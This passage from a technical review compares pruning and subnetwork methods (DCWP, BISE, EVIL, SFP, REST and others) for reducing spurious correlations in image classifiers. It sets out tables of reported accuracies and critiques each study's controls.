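| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 62.4 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 81.7 | 80.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 98.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.0 | 23.9 | 27.9 | 35.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 28.0 | 27.8 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 56.2 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 60.4 |

Modular risk minimisation stayed within two points of ordinary training on the first two datasets, so a mask learned from the biased images without reweighting made almost no difference. DCWP scored highest in every row, but it came close to solving only the digits. On BFFHQ it was about ten points better than guessing.

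### Separating pruning from reweighting

DCWP makes several changes, most of which do not involve subnetworks. An ablation on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images switches these changes on and off.

| Pruning | Oversampling in fine-tuning | Alignment loss | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 43.1% |
| yes | no | no | 50.3% |
| no | yes | no | 73.2% |
| no | yes | yes | 79.3% |
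| yes | yes | no | 84.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 88.0% |

Oversampling alone raised the dense network's accuracy by 30 points. Pruning then raised it another 11.6 points, from 73.2% to 84.8%, which removed 43% of the remaining errors. On CelebA, the complete method without its pruning step reached 67.9% on the worst group, compared with 47.0% for ordinary training, and pruning raised this to 79.3%. Average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.5%. Pruning therefore helped in both experiments, but less than reweighting did.

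In the second row of the table, the search used the oversampled images but the fine-tuning used the ordinary loss on biased data, and accuracy ended at 50.3%. Either the mask had not cut off the colour signal, or the surviving weights learned to use colour again. This result goes against Nahon and colleagues' claim that a masked architecture cannot learn the bias, though it is not quite a direct test because the mask was different.

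The ablation has two weaknesses. It used plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser chosen to lower the baseline and make each part's contribution more visible. The dense network scored 43.1% here and 81.7% in the main experiment at the same ratio, so changing the optimiser mattered more than pruning did. The ablation also did not include a random mask of the same size, so it is unclear whether the gain came from removing the right weights or from having fewer of them.

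Le and colleagues, whose *Out of Spuriousity* proposes a competing method, got less favourable results when they reran DCWP with about half of the weights removed. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.2%, against 49.7% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds it was only 66.4%, against 74.9% for ordinary training, and average accuracy also fell, from 91.5% to 82.2%. Their dense network fitted about 99% of its training data, which left too few mistakes to build the list from, so they had to use mistakes from earlier in training. DCWP is therefore hard to apply to a finished network that no longer makes mistakes on its training data.

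### Frozen weights and labels of the spurious feature

DCWP retrains the surviving weights, so its results don't show that the network already contained the robust classifier before retraining. Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), a method from De Moura Matos and colleagues, can skip retraining. It learns which neurons to delete from a trained network and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

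BISE gives each neuron or filter one score, starting at zero, and multiplies the unit's output by 1 if the score is zero or higher and by 0 otherwise. Because it gates whole units, it learns only 3,840 scores for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, and 46,848 for BERT, a language model with 109 million. The search uses a straight-through estimator and a falling temperature.

The loss has two parts, as in *Debiasing surgeon*, but both must now work on biased data. The first part is a reweighted classification loss. If there are C classes and a share ρ of the images is bias-aligned, the weights are

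- 1 / (Cρ) for a bias-aligned image
- (C − 1) / (C(1 − ρ)) for a bias-conflicting one.

With ten classes and ρ = 0.99, these weights are 0.10 and 90. Bias-aligned images then carry a tenth of the total weight, which matches their share of a balanced test set with ten colours. The second part penalises the information about the spurious feature that an extra head can extract from the representation. On biased data this could penalise the network for recognising digits, because the digit alone predicts the colour 99% of the time. De Moura Matos and colleagues therefore compute the penalty only on bias-conflicting images.

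In their ablation on Biased MNIST at 99% bias, reweighting accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy here too. A mask learned with neither part reached 91.9%, one with reweighting alone 96.0%, one with the information penalty alone 91.1%, and one with both 96.1%. The penalty mainly removed more units.

The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, except for CivilComments, where it gives worst-group accuracy. The "final mask" is the one at the end of the search, and the "selected mask" is the one that did best on an unbiased validation set, where such a set was available.

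| Dataset (bias-aligned share) | Dense network | Final mask | Selected mask | Mask and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST (99%) | 88.9 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Biased MNIST (99.5%) | 75.1 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 96.3 |
| Biased MNIST (99.7%) | 66.1 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Biased MNIST (99.9%) | 10.0 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 60.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (95%) | 47.2 | 55.4 | – | 57.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (98%) | 33.4 | 42.8 | – | 50.5 |
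| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (99%) | 26.9 | 23.1 | – | 42.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (99.5%) | 22.0 | 21.9 | – | 34.2 |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 58.2 | 60.3 | – | 70.6 |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 67.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

The clearest success was on CelebA, where deleting units raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the 91.4% of the best competing method, and cut the arithmetic to 45% of the original. On Biased MNIST, the choice of units clearly mattered. When De Moura Matos and colleagues instead deleted filters by size, accuracy never rose above the dense network's at any sparsity they tested, and when they deleted filters at random, it fell quickly.

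On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the mask helped when 95% or 98% of the images were bias-aligned, but not when 99% or more were. At 99%, the standard deviation across three seeds was 11 points. The paper's explanation for failures is that the dense network may contain no robust subnetwork. This is plausible for Biased MNIST at 99.9%, where a search with balanced images also failed. It is less plausible for Corrupted CIFAR-10, because Nahon and colleagues' search with balanced images more than doubled the accuracy of a similar network at 99.5%. Their search deleted only a few per cent of the weights, while BISE deleted 78% to 92%. A robust subnetwork probably existed, but the search with biased data did not find it.

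Multi-Color MNIST, which has two spurious colours, was also hard. On images where both colours conflicted with the digit, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 13.7%. The best competing method reached 24.1%.

Fine-tuning with the reweighted loss on the same biased data helped on every dataset. At 99.9% on Biased MNIST it raised accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5%, so most of the final accuracy was gained after pruning. None of these comparisons includes a dense network fine-tuned with the same loss, which is the control most needed after Park and colleagues' ablation.

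Another test suggests that the mask reduces reliance on colour without isolating a part of the network that encodes only core features. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a new classifier to predict the background colour from each network's representation, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Its accuracy was 97.6% for the dense network and 82.1% for the subnetwork. The subnetwork classified digits with 96% accuracy even though its representation retained most of the colour information.

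Some of the remaining error may come from batch normalisation layers, which rescale each signal using averages recorded when all the units were present. Updating only these averages during the search raised accuracy at 99.7% from 90.8% to 94.0%.

### Pseudo-labels

BISE needs a label for the spurious feature of each training image, so it can't be used against biases that nobody has noticed. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested a version without these labels. They trained a second network for one epoch and used its predictions as the labels, assuming that a network learns the spurious feature first. Park and colleagues' list of mistakes is based on the same idea.

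On Biased MNIST at 99.7%, accuracy was 90.4% with pseudo-labels and 90.8% with real ones. On CelebA, the selected mask scored 87.5% with pseudo-labels and 89.7% with real ones, though this result comes from the best three seeds. Random errors in the real labels also did limited damage, and the mask still beat the dense network at every noise level tested, sometimes by a small margin.

Colour and image damage are easy to learn, so a weak network learns them first. If the core feature were as easy to learn as the spurious one, the network's mistakes would be of little use for identifying bias-conflicting images.

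### The value of an unbiased validation set

BISE searches for a mask over about 100 passes through the data, and an unbiased validation set can be used to choose the best mask found along the way. On CivilComments, the final mask had a worst-group accuracy of 67.9%, compared with 80.4% for the selected mask and 59.6% for the dense network. About 60% of the selected mask's 21-point gain over the dense network therefore depended on data outside the biased training set. The final mask had also removed 46% of the prunable units, compared with 26% for the selected one, so the search seems to have pruned too much.

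Selection mattered much less elsewhere. It added 0.4 to 2.5 points on Biased MNIST at 99% to 99.7%. On CelebA it lowered the test score slightly, but with pseudo-labels it added 2.4 points. The 80.4% on CivilComments matches the score of Group DRO, which trains all the weights. Both scores come from a coarse version of the benchmark that merges all demographic mentions into one, so they are not comparable with the roughly 70% that Kirichenko and colleagues report for Group DRO.

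Using validation data in this way also makes this kind of search less distinct from one guided by unbiased data. Choosing among 100 masks takes much less information than training thousands of gates, but anyone with a balanced validation set could also use it to fit a new last layer.

### Clusters in place of labels

Le and colleagues use no labels for the spurious feature, even to choose settings. They observe that a biased network tends to give similar representations to images with the same spurious feature. They took a network trained on hair colour and, without using any labels, split its representations of CelebA images into eight clusters. The clusters were 97.3% pure by gender and 97.0% by hair colour, although the network was trained without gender labels.

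Their method uses the clusters to build a small, balanced training set:

1. Call a cluster dominated by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class.
2. Collect the images that sit in a cluster dominated by some other class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. These are probably bias-conflicting.
3. Fill up each class to the same number of images by drawing evenly from its own clusters and the mixed ones. The result is usually about 10% of the training data.

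The mask search runs on this set while the weights stay frozen. A contrastive loss pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. The search removes about half of the weights, and then fine-tuning on the small set runs for a few epochs.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. ISIC is a set of skin photographs for detecting cancer. A coloured patch appears on the skin in 8,349 of its 17,881 benign cases and in none of its malignant cases. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant cases to create the missing group.

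| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| DCWP, rerun by Le and colleagues | 73.2 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| New last layer, images from the clusters | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
| Mask and fine-tuning, images from the clusters | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| New last layer, images balanced with group labels | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

The third and fourth rows use the same small set, so they come close to the equal-data comparison that was missing from the searches with unbiased images. The mask with fine-tuning beat the new last layer by 22, 26 and 7 points. The clusters probably balance the groups imperfectly, which seems to hurt a new last layer more. But the mask method also uses a contrastive loss and updates all the surviving weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. On Waterbirds, it remains nine points behind the new last layer that used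 real group labels.

### Environment labels

In *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) use a different source of information, the environment each image came from. They argue that a search guided only by class labels cannot reliably tell core weights from spurious ones. As evidence, they show that with modular risk minimisation and Sparse IRM, the gradients on the weights kept in the subnetwork varied almost as much between environments as the gradients on the deleted weights.

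The EVIL method trains the kept weights to predict the class and the deleted weights to predict the environment. Every 300 steps, it drops the kept weights with the smallest gradients on the class task and brings back the deleted weights with the smallest gradients on the environment task. Deleted weights with a large gradient on the environment task probably respond to features specific to one environment, so they stay out. The number of swaps shrinks over time. At step 1,000 of 5,000, EVIL swaps about 18% as many weights as it keeps, and by the end it swaps none.

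Huang and colleagues tested EVIL on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets in which the test environment is absent from training. At 60% sparsity, EVIL averaged 66.2% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 63.8% for dense ERM. EVIL also beat modular risk minimisation and Sparse IRM at every sparsity, and at 60% it was 1.5 points ahead of the better of the two. Replacing the environment task with the class task made results worse on all the datasets, which supports the idea behind the method.

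The comparison with the dense network is less reliable. At 20% sparsity, EVIL averaged 62.7% accuracy and modular risk minimisation averaged 59.0%, both below the dense network's 63.8%. Removing a fifth of the weights of a large ResNet-50 should do little harm, and some of the dense results come from earlier papers, so the set-ups may not match. DomainBed also mostly tests changes of style, such as photographs against drawings. Its version of Colored MNIST is the one clear case of a spurious correlation, and there EVIL raised accuracy from 34.2% to 39.4%.

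### Low loss as a sign of bias

Wang and colleagues look for the bias-aligned images instead of the bias-conflicting ones. Their method, SFP, assumes that when an image has an unusually low loss, the spurious feature is the reason. During training, it penalizes the activations that these images produce in every layer, which makes the network less likely to develop features for them.

To decide which losses are low, SFP uses the share of unbiased images in the training set, p_o, and the highest and lowest losses in the current batch. Its formulas simplify, because the biased and unbiased shares sum to one, and the margin becomes

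p_o × (highest loss − lowest loss).

If 30% of the images are unbiased and the losses run from 0.1 to 1.1, the margin is 0.3. In the 2024 version of *SFP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues subtract the margin from the previous average loss. With an average of 0.5, they would penalise images with a loss below 0.2. The pseudocode in the 2022 preprint adds the margin instead, so it would penalise images with a loss below 0.8, which could include many bias-conflicting images.

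The penalty also acts on all the activations of a low-loss image, the cow as well as the grass. The rationale for SFP is that the other images, which are not penalised, preserve the cow features. That is easier when such images are common, as they were in Wang and colleagues' fairly mild benchmark. On its coloured digits, SFP reached 84.3%, about three points more than modular risk minimisation. On SceneObject it reached 28.4%, one point more than ERM.

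Accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the value the theory recommends, accuracy was 86.3% at 57% sparsity. Shifting the value by one in either direction lowered accuracy to 73.0% or 76.2%. SFP also did well on DomainBed, averaging 72.8%. The paper gives ERM's average as 70.6%, but the seven listed scores average 68.1%, so SFP's gain over ERM is larger than reported.

### Training a sparse network from the start

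All the methods so far train a dense network or at least start from one. *REST* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) starts from a random sparse network and never trains the dense one. It periodically deletes the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections elsewhere, and it counts bias-conflicting images more heavily in the loss. Training a ResNet-18 this way took about 2% of the arithmetic needed to train the dense network.

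REST's accuracy gains over ERM were small on two of the three datasets. With 0.5% bias-conflicting images, REST scored 48.3% on Colored MNIST and 26.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 45.7% and 25.9% for ERM. The paper's introduction reports gains of 28.3 and 9.9 points for these two cases, which its results do not support. On BFFHQ the gain was large, from 41.8% to 63.5%, with a network of only about 5,600 weights.

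The most informative comparison is with RigL, an existing method for training sparse networks, used here without reweighting. RigL did worse than the dense network at every ratio on Colored MNIST (36.3% against 45.7% at the hardest ratio) and about the same or slightly worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Sparsity alone helped only on BFFHQ, where it raised accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. As with Sparse IRM, limiting the number of weights did little without information about which images break the correlation. The published results don't include a dense network trained with the same reweighting, so they don't show how much sparsity adds to reweighting.

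### What each method assumes

"Only biased training data" covers a wide range of requirements.

| Method | Environment labels | Labels of the spurious feature | Unbiased validation data | Fine-tuning after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP (Park and colleagues) | no | no; uses a biased network's mistakes | to choose the model on BFFHQ | yes |
| BISE (De Moura Matos and colleagues) | no | yes, or pseudo-labels | for its best result on CivilComments | optional |
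| Clustering (Le and colleagues) | no | no | no | yes |
| EVIL (Huang and colleagues) | yes | no | no | none; weights and mask train together |
| SFP (Wang and colleagues) | no | no, but needs the share of unbiased images | none described | none; weights and mask train together |
| REST (Zhao and colleagues) | no | must know which images are bias-conflicting | unclear; reports the best of several sparsities | none; weights and mask train together |

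The clustering method needs the least information. BISE is the only method in this group that can leave the weights unchanged, so its results without fine-tuning are the most relevant to whether a trained network already contains a robust subnetwork. The other methods show that a sparse network can become more robust when its weights also change.

Comparing scores across papers cannot show which method is best. DisEnt, a method that swaps features between images during training, scored 86.7% on Colored MNIST at 0.5% in Park and colleagues' experiments and 43.1% in Zhao and colleagues'. Ordinary training scored 62.4% and 45.7% respectively. The two papers use different coloured digits, networks and training settings, and these differences together change a score by more than pruning does in any of the ablations.

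## Studies of training dynamics and learning speed

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns training speed as well as accuracy, and on ordinary image data small winning tickets reached their lowest validation loss in fewer steps than the dense network. On biased data, a fast fall in the loss can be a bad sign, because a network that learns the background fits 95% of its training images before it has learned anything about cows. A more useful measure is the time until the core feature determines the network's answers. A subnetwork without the connections for the spurious feature might reach that point sooner, if the spurious feature delays learning of the core one and the two occupy separate parts of the network.

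### Boolean tasks with adjustable difficulty

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured the delay on artificial data with adjustable difficulty for each feature. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of some entries, the spurious feature is a function of others, and the rest are irrelevant. The label always equals the core feature. The confounder strength λ is the share of examples in which the two features agree. At λ = 0.5 the two features are uncorrelated, and at λ = 0.9 the data are 90% bias-aligned.

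The features come in two kinds:

- A parity function of degree d multiplies d entries together. Changing any one of them flips the result, so a network gains nothing from learning only some of the entries, and the difficulty grows exponentially with d.
- A staircase function takes the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to a product of d entries. A network can learn it one term at a time, and the difficulty grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues consider it closer to real image tasks.

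The experiments used a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on a constant supply of new examples so that it could not succeed by memorising. An epoch was 10,000 examples, or about 156 training steps. The paper counts the epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced inputs. It treats this correlation as the mean accuracy over the groups, but correlation runs from −1 to 1, so 0.95 corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

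Spurious correlations delayed learning of the core feature, and simpler spurious features delayed it more. Even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to about 0.8, beyond which the number of epochs needed to learn the core feature rose steeply.

With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, so a dense network can become accurate on bias-conflicting examples without pruning if it trains for long enough. The result was different with limited data. A network trained on 60,000 examples of a hard staircase task, with a spurious feature of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14 and λ = 0.9, reached a final core correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

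### Where the delay comes from

The first of the delay's two causes is that the spurious feature gets a head start. For parity features, Qiu and colleagues derive how strongly the first training step pushes the weights on each feature's entries, compared with the weights on irrelevant entries. With 21 entries, a spurious feature of degree 4, a core feature of degree 10, and λ = 0.9, their formula gives a push about 16 times as strong for the spurious feature. The advantage grows with the difference in degree.

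The second cause takes effect once the network has learned the spurious feature. The best it can do with that feature alone is to predict the label with confidence λ. The remaining error is then 1 − λ on each bias-aligned example and λ on each bias-conflicting one, which averages 2λ(1 − λ). A network that had learned nothing would have an average error of ½. Since the error drives learning, the gradient on the core weights shrinks by a factor of 4λ(1 − λ):

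| λ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core gradient, relative to no correlation | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The factor barely changes at first and then drops sharply, which resembles the measured threshold. Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the threshold. The spurious feature gets the stronger gradient only when the correlation is strong enough, and spurious neurons are harder for gradient descent to undo at high λ. The delay also shrinks as the core feature develops, and by their formula the factor rises towards 2√(λ(1 − λ)), which is 0.6 at λ = 0.9.

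A good mask could therefore speed up learning. If a mask removed the spurious part of the network at λ = 0.9, the core gradient would return to full strength, an early gain of up to 2.8 times. The gain would last only if the remaining neurons did not relearn the spurious feature from the same biased data. A poor mask could slow learning instead. Qiu and colleagues point out that neurons devoted to the spurious feature use up capacity, so a small network may never learn the core feature.

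Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found the same order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They separated the bird from the background in the training images and recorded the network's output for each part alone. For landbirds on land, the output from the background converged much faster than the output from the bird. They also prove, for very wide networks whose training is nearly linear, that the spurious feature dominates early training if

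βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of bias-aligned examples. With α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With α = 0.6, it must be five times as strong. During that early period, the expected loss is below ln 2, the loss of an undecided classifier, on bias-aligned examples and above it on bias-conflicting ones. Neither paper prunes anything in these experiments, so they measure the problem that a mask would have to solve.

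### Two groups of neurons

Qiu and colleagues found that hidden neurons in the Boolean networks divided into a spurious group, with large weights on the spurious entries, and a core group. The spurious neurons specialised early, and almost all stayed specialised. The neurons that later developed large core weights were those that had not specialised in the spurious feature at the start. A four-layer network trained on a staircase task showed a similar division, with core neurons in one layer drawing mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

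The evidence is weaker for images. Qiu and colleagues fitted two new classifiers to the final hidden layer of a trained network, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, and listed the neurons with a sizeable weight in each. In a ResNet-50, that layer has 2,048 neurons. The last column below gives the overlap expected if the two lists were chosen at random from those neurons.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | On both lists | Expected by chance |
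|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino (an image of each feature, joined) | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The small overlap is weak evidence for the two distinct subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues infer from it, because two short lists drawn from 2,048 neurons would rarely overlap much, and these overlap slightly more than chance predicts. Deleting the shared neurons did little damage. On Waterbirds, the core correlation fell from 0.834 to 0.779 and the spurious one from 0.826 to 0.816. A classifier can therefore read each feature without the shared neurons, but the core neurons may still carry background information. Testing this would require trying to predict the background from those neurons alone.

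The theory does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that the network consists of a spurious part and a core part. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it looks particularly difficult to prove that these parts stay separate.

### Why the spurious group persists

The spurious group persisted after the network had learned the core feature. At λ of about 0.6, it faded later in training. At high λ, a new classifier could still recover the spurious feature from the hidden layer after long training, and the weights attached to the group stayed large, even with a penalty on large weights.

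Suppose the core part adds γ_c to the score for the right answer, and the spurious part adds γ_s when it agrees with the label and subtracts γ_s when it does not. With φ as the sigmoid function, the average loss is

−λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s)

For any finite γ_c, the best γ_s is above zero whenever λ is above 0.5. As γ_c grows without limit, the formula gives a limit of ½ ln(λ / (1 − λ)), about 1.1 for λ = 0.9, and not zero as the paper states. So ordinary training gives no reason to remove the spurious group, however long it lasts.

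A persistent spurious group does not always cause errors. Once γ_c exceeds γ_s on every example, the core feature determines every answer, so deleting the spurious group with a mask would change the network's confidence but not its accuracy. The spurious group harms accuracy when the core part is weak, as it is early in training or with few examples.

### How last-layer retraining works here

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that fitting a new last layer to balanced data can improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues compared the mean last-layer weight for each group of neurons before and after retraining with a strong penalty on large weights.

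| | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Ratio | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Retrained on the biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

The penalty shrank all the weights, but retraining on balanced data reduced those attached to spurious neurons almost to zero. A weight of 0.01 on a neuron's output has nearly the same effect as deleting the neuron, so last-layer retraining on this task amounts to structured pruning of the spurious group. Retraining on biased data also shrank these weights, but less, probably because the penalty discourages using two features when one explains every label. The benefit was largest early in training, before the network had learned the core feature confidently.

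On the hard staircase task, retraining the last layer raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62, well below the 0.76 of a network trained without the spurious correlation. On a hard Domino task, with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the spurious one, it raised the core correlation from 0.375 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for clean training.

These harder tasks also undermine methods that, like DCWP, use a biased network's early mistakes to find bias-conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues compared the examples found this way with the true set using the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. On both hard tasks the score stayed below 0.5 throughout training, because the network learned both features at once and its mistakes never came mainly from the spurious one. Giving the identified examples more weight left worst-group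 accuracy at 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the Domino task. Qiu and colleagues did not test DCWP itself.

### Resetting the surviving weights or keeping them

Park and colleagues retrain a subnetwork from its trained weights, while Zhang and colleagues retrain theirs from its original weights and attribute the benefit to the subnetwork's structure. Zhang and colleagues report that the structure they learned does not change with the kind of colour relationship in the data.

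Park and colleagues compared fine-tuning a pruned network with resetting its weights on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images. For fine-tuning, they trained the dense network for 2,000 iterations, searched for a mask, and trained the surviving weights for another 1,000. For resetting, they used a mask learned with the same debiased objective, returned the surviving weights to their starting values, and trained them for 3,000 iterations. Resetting was considerably better than ordinary training, but fine-tuning gave higher accuracy and made most of its gains within a few iterations.

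Although each final network received 3,000 iterations, the reset version needs more training overall because its mask search starts from a trained dense network. If training that network takes 2,000 iterations, resetting uses 5,000 weight updates and fine-tuning uses 3,000, excluding the mask search in both cases.

This is a good practical argument for keeping the weights, but it is weaker evidence about whether the subnetwork learns quickly, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode much of the task. In Park and colleagues' visualisation, the network's representations of test images were misaligned by colour before pruning. After pruning, they grouped by digit, although the remaining weights had not changed. Fine-tuning therefore had little left to learn, while the reset network had to learn the digits from the beginning.

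The experiment also lacks comparisons with rewinding to an early training step, which made tickets work in larger networks when a full reset failed, and with a random mask of the same sparsity. Without the random mask, a reader can't tell how much of the reset network's gain came from the mask's structure. The retraining loss could also matter, since the choice of loss after pruning changed accuracy by more than 30 points in DCWP's ablation. The main text specifies the debiased objective for the reset version's mask search but not for its retraining.

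### Transplanting a trained subnetwork

Another way to test whether a subnetwork helps learning is to put it into a new network. In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) do this with a method they call subtask induction. They find a subnetwork that performs part of a task, copy its trained weights into a randomly initialised network, freeze them, and train the other weights on a new task. The result is a dense network with a fixed, pretrained part, so it is not a winning ticket.

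Their arithmetic experiment used two tasks that share the term ab. A small GPT-2-style model first learned to compute a + ab modulo 7 from 200,000 examples. They then used 50,000 examples to search for a mask that isolates a subnetwork computing only ab. A new model received that subnetwork and had to learn a² + ab.

Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick made the new training data deliberately ambiguous. In 1,000 examples the two inputs were identical, so a² + ab, 2a² and a² + b² all gave the right answer. Like bias-aligned images, these examples fit the wrong rules as well as the right one. The researchers then added between 10 and 10,000 examples with independently drawn inputs, which can rule out the wrong rules, much as bias-conflicting images do.

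With 1,000 such examples, models with the transplanted subnetwork reached nearly perfect accuracy, while models trained from scratch averaged 50.6%. The subnetworks contained as little as 3.2% of the parameters, yet worked at least as well as copying the entire trained model. The choice of weights mattered, because models given randomly chosen weights from the same trained model, with the same number in each layer, did better than models trained from scratch but needed about six times as many examples to generalise perfectly as those with the chosen subnetwork. Every model trained for 100 epochs, so the experiment shows a saving in data but does not measure learning speed in steps.

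In the second experiment, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick removed texture from ImageNet photographs but kept shape, by dividing each photograph into segments and giving every pixel in a segment the segment's average colour. A ResNet-18 scored 95.4% on ordinary photographs from 16 classes but 36.8% on the altered ones. A mask that kept 14.9% of its parameters raised its score on the altered photographs to 73.8%. On the same photographs, a mask raised the score of a vision transformer, another type of image network, from 57.3% to 76.1%.

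They then transplanted the subnetworks and trained the remaining weights on 213,000 ordinary photographs. The last column of the table gives accuracy by shape on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Texture removed | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, transplanted subnetwork | 80.7% | 55.6% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 68.9% | 24.7% | 15.9% |
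| ResNet-18, pretrained with a new last layer | 95.4% | 36.8% | 18.9% |
| Vision transformer, transplanted subnetwork | 83.4% | 66.0% | 20.0% |
| Vision transformer, from scratch | 58.4% | 23.4% | 12.1% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with a new last layer | 97.1% | 57.3% | 28.5% |

The networks with transplants also reached higher accuracy in fewer steps than those trained from scratch, and they kept their accuracy on texture-free images throughout training. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that the same network learned faster and relied less on a misleading cue.

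The image experiment has no random-subnetwork control, though, so any set of pretrained weights might have produced some of the gain. The transplanted ResNet weights had been trained on 1.28 million images, and the comparison with a network trained on 213,000 doesn't account for this. The networks with transplanted weights were also less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring almost 15 points below the pretrained ResNet-18.

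### Tickets that shorten the delay before generalisation

Some networks fit their training data perfectly long before they do well on test data, a pattern known as grokking. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) tested whether a lottery ticket removes this delay. The main task was addition modulo 67, and the networks trained on 40% of 2,211 number pairs.

Researchers trained a dense network, removed the smallest 60% of its weights in one step, and reset the rest to their starting values. The resulting subnetwork is called a "grokked ticket" if the dense network had already generalised when the ticket was taken. They measured the delay in generalisation by dividing the time at which test accuracy passed 95% by the time at which training accuracy did. In the grokked ticket, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The ratio was lowest at 70% sparsity,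 and at 90% the ticket failed to generalise.

At high sparsity the tickets fit the training data more slowly, so they did not speed up learning in general. They did shorten the time between memorising and generalising, much as a robust subnetwork should shorten the time between learning the spurious feature and learning the core one. The analogy is loose because these tasks contain no spurious feature.

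Two controls strengthen the result. Dense networks whose starting weights had the same total size as the ticket's generalised much later than the ticket. Random masks of equal sparsity, and masks from three methods that score weights before training, did not shorten the delay, and the three scoring methods did worse than the dense network. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the ticket's structure is responsible. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because neither control tested the grokked ticket's own mask with fresh starting weights, so the effect may depend on the combination of mask and weights.

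The epoch at which the mask is taken also matters. Tickets taken before epoch 25,000 did not generalise fully, even though they started from the same weights as the later ones. Minegishi and colleagues compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart and found that they changed most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was rising fastest. The useful mask therefore seems to emerge during dense training.

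They also froze the weights of a network that had memorised its training data and searched for a mask with edge-popup, a method that gives each weight a trainable score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. After 2,000 epochs, the subnetwork reached 92% test accuracy. Ordinary training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, had reached 95% by epoch 1,000. The mask result could mean that the memorising network already contained a generalising part that its output did not use, or equally that the search assembled that part from weights that had served memorisation.

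### Starting closer to the solution

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* offers a possible reason why tickets learn quickly. Its small networks learn logical formulas made of clauses, each true if all four of its inputs are true. A neuron that detects a clause develops positive weights on those four inputs. The paper measures how far a neuron is from this pattern by counting the weights that have the wrong sign or are too small. With a threshold of 0.5, the weights (0.9, 0.8, −0.1, 0.7) are one step away.

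In one example, the dense network reached 97.8% accuracy. A mask that kept only its largest 25% of weights gave 72.5% accuracy with the trained values and 85.6% with the untrained starting values. Training the subnetwork from those starting values raised accuracy to 96.3%. Each pattern is a sum over many weights, so deleting some of them changes the sum. The deletions had created many of the required patterns before the ticket was trained.

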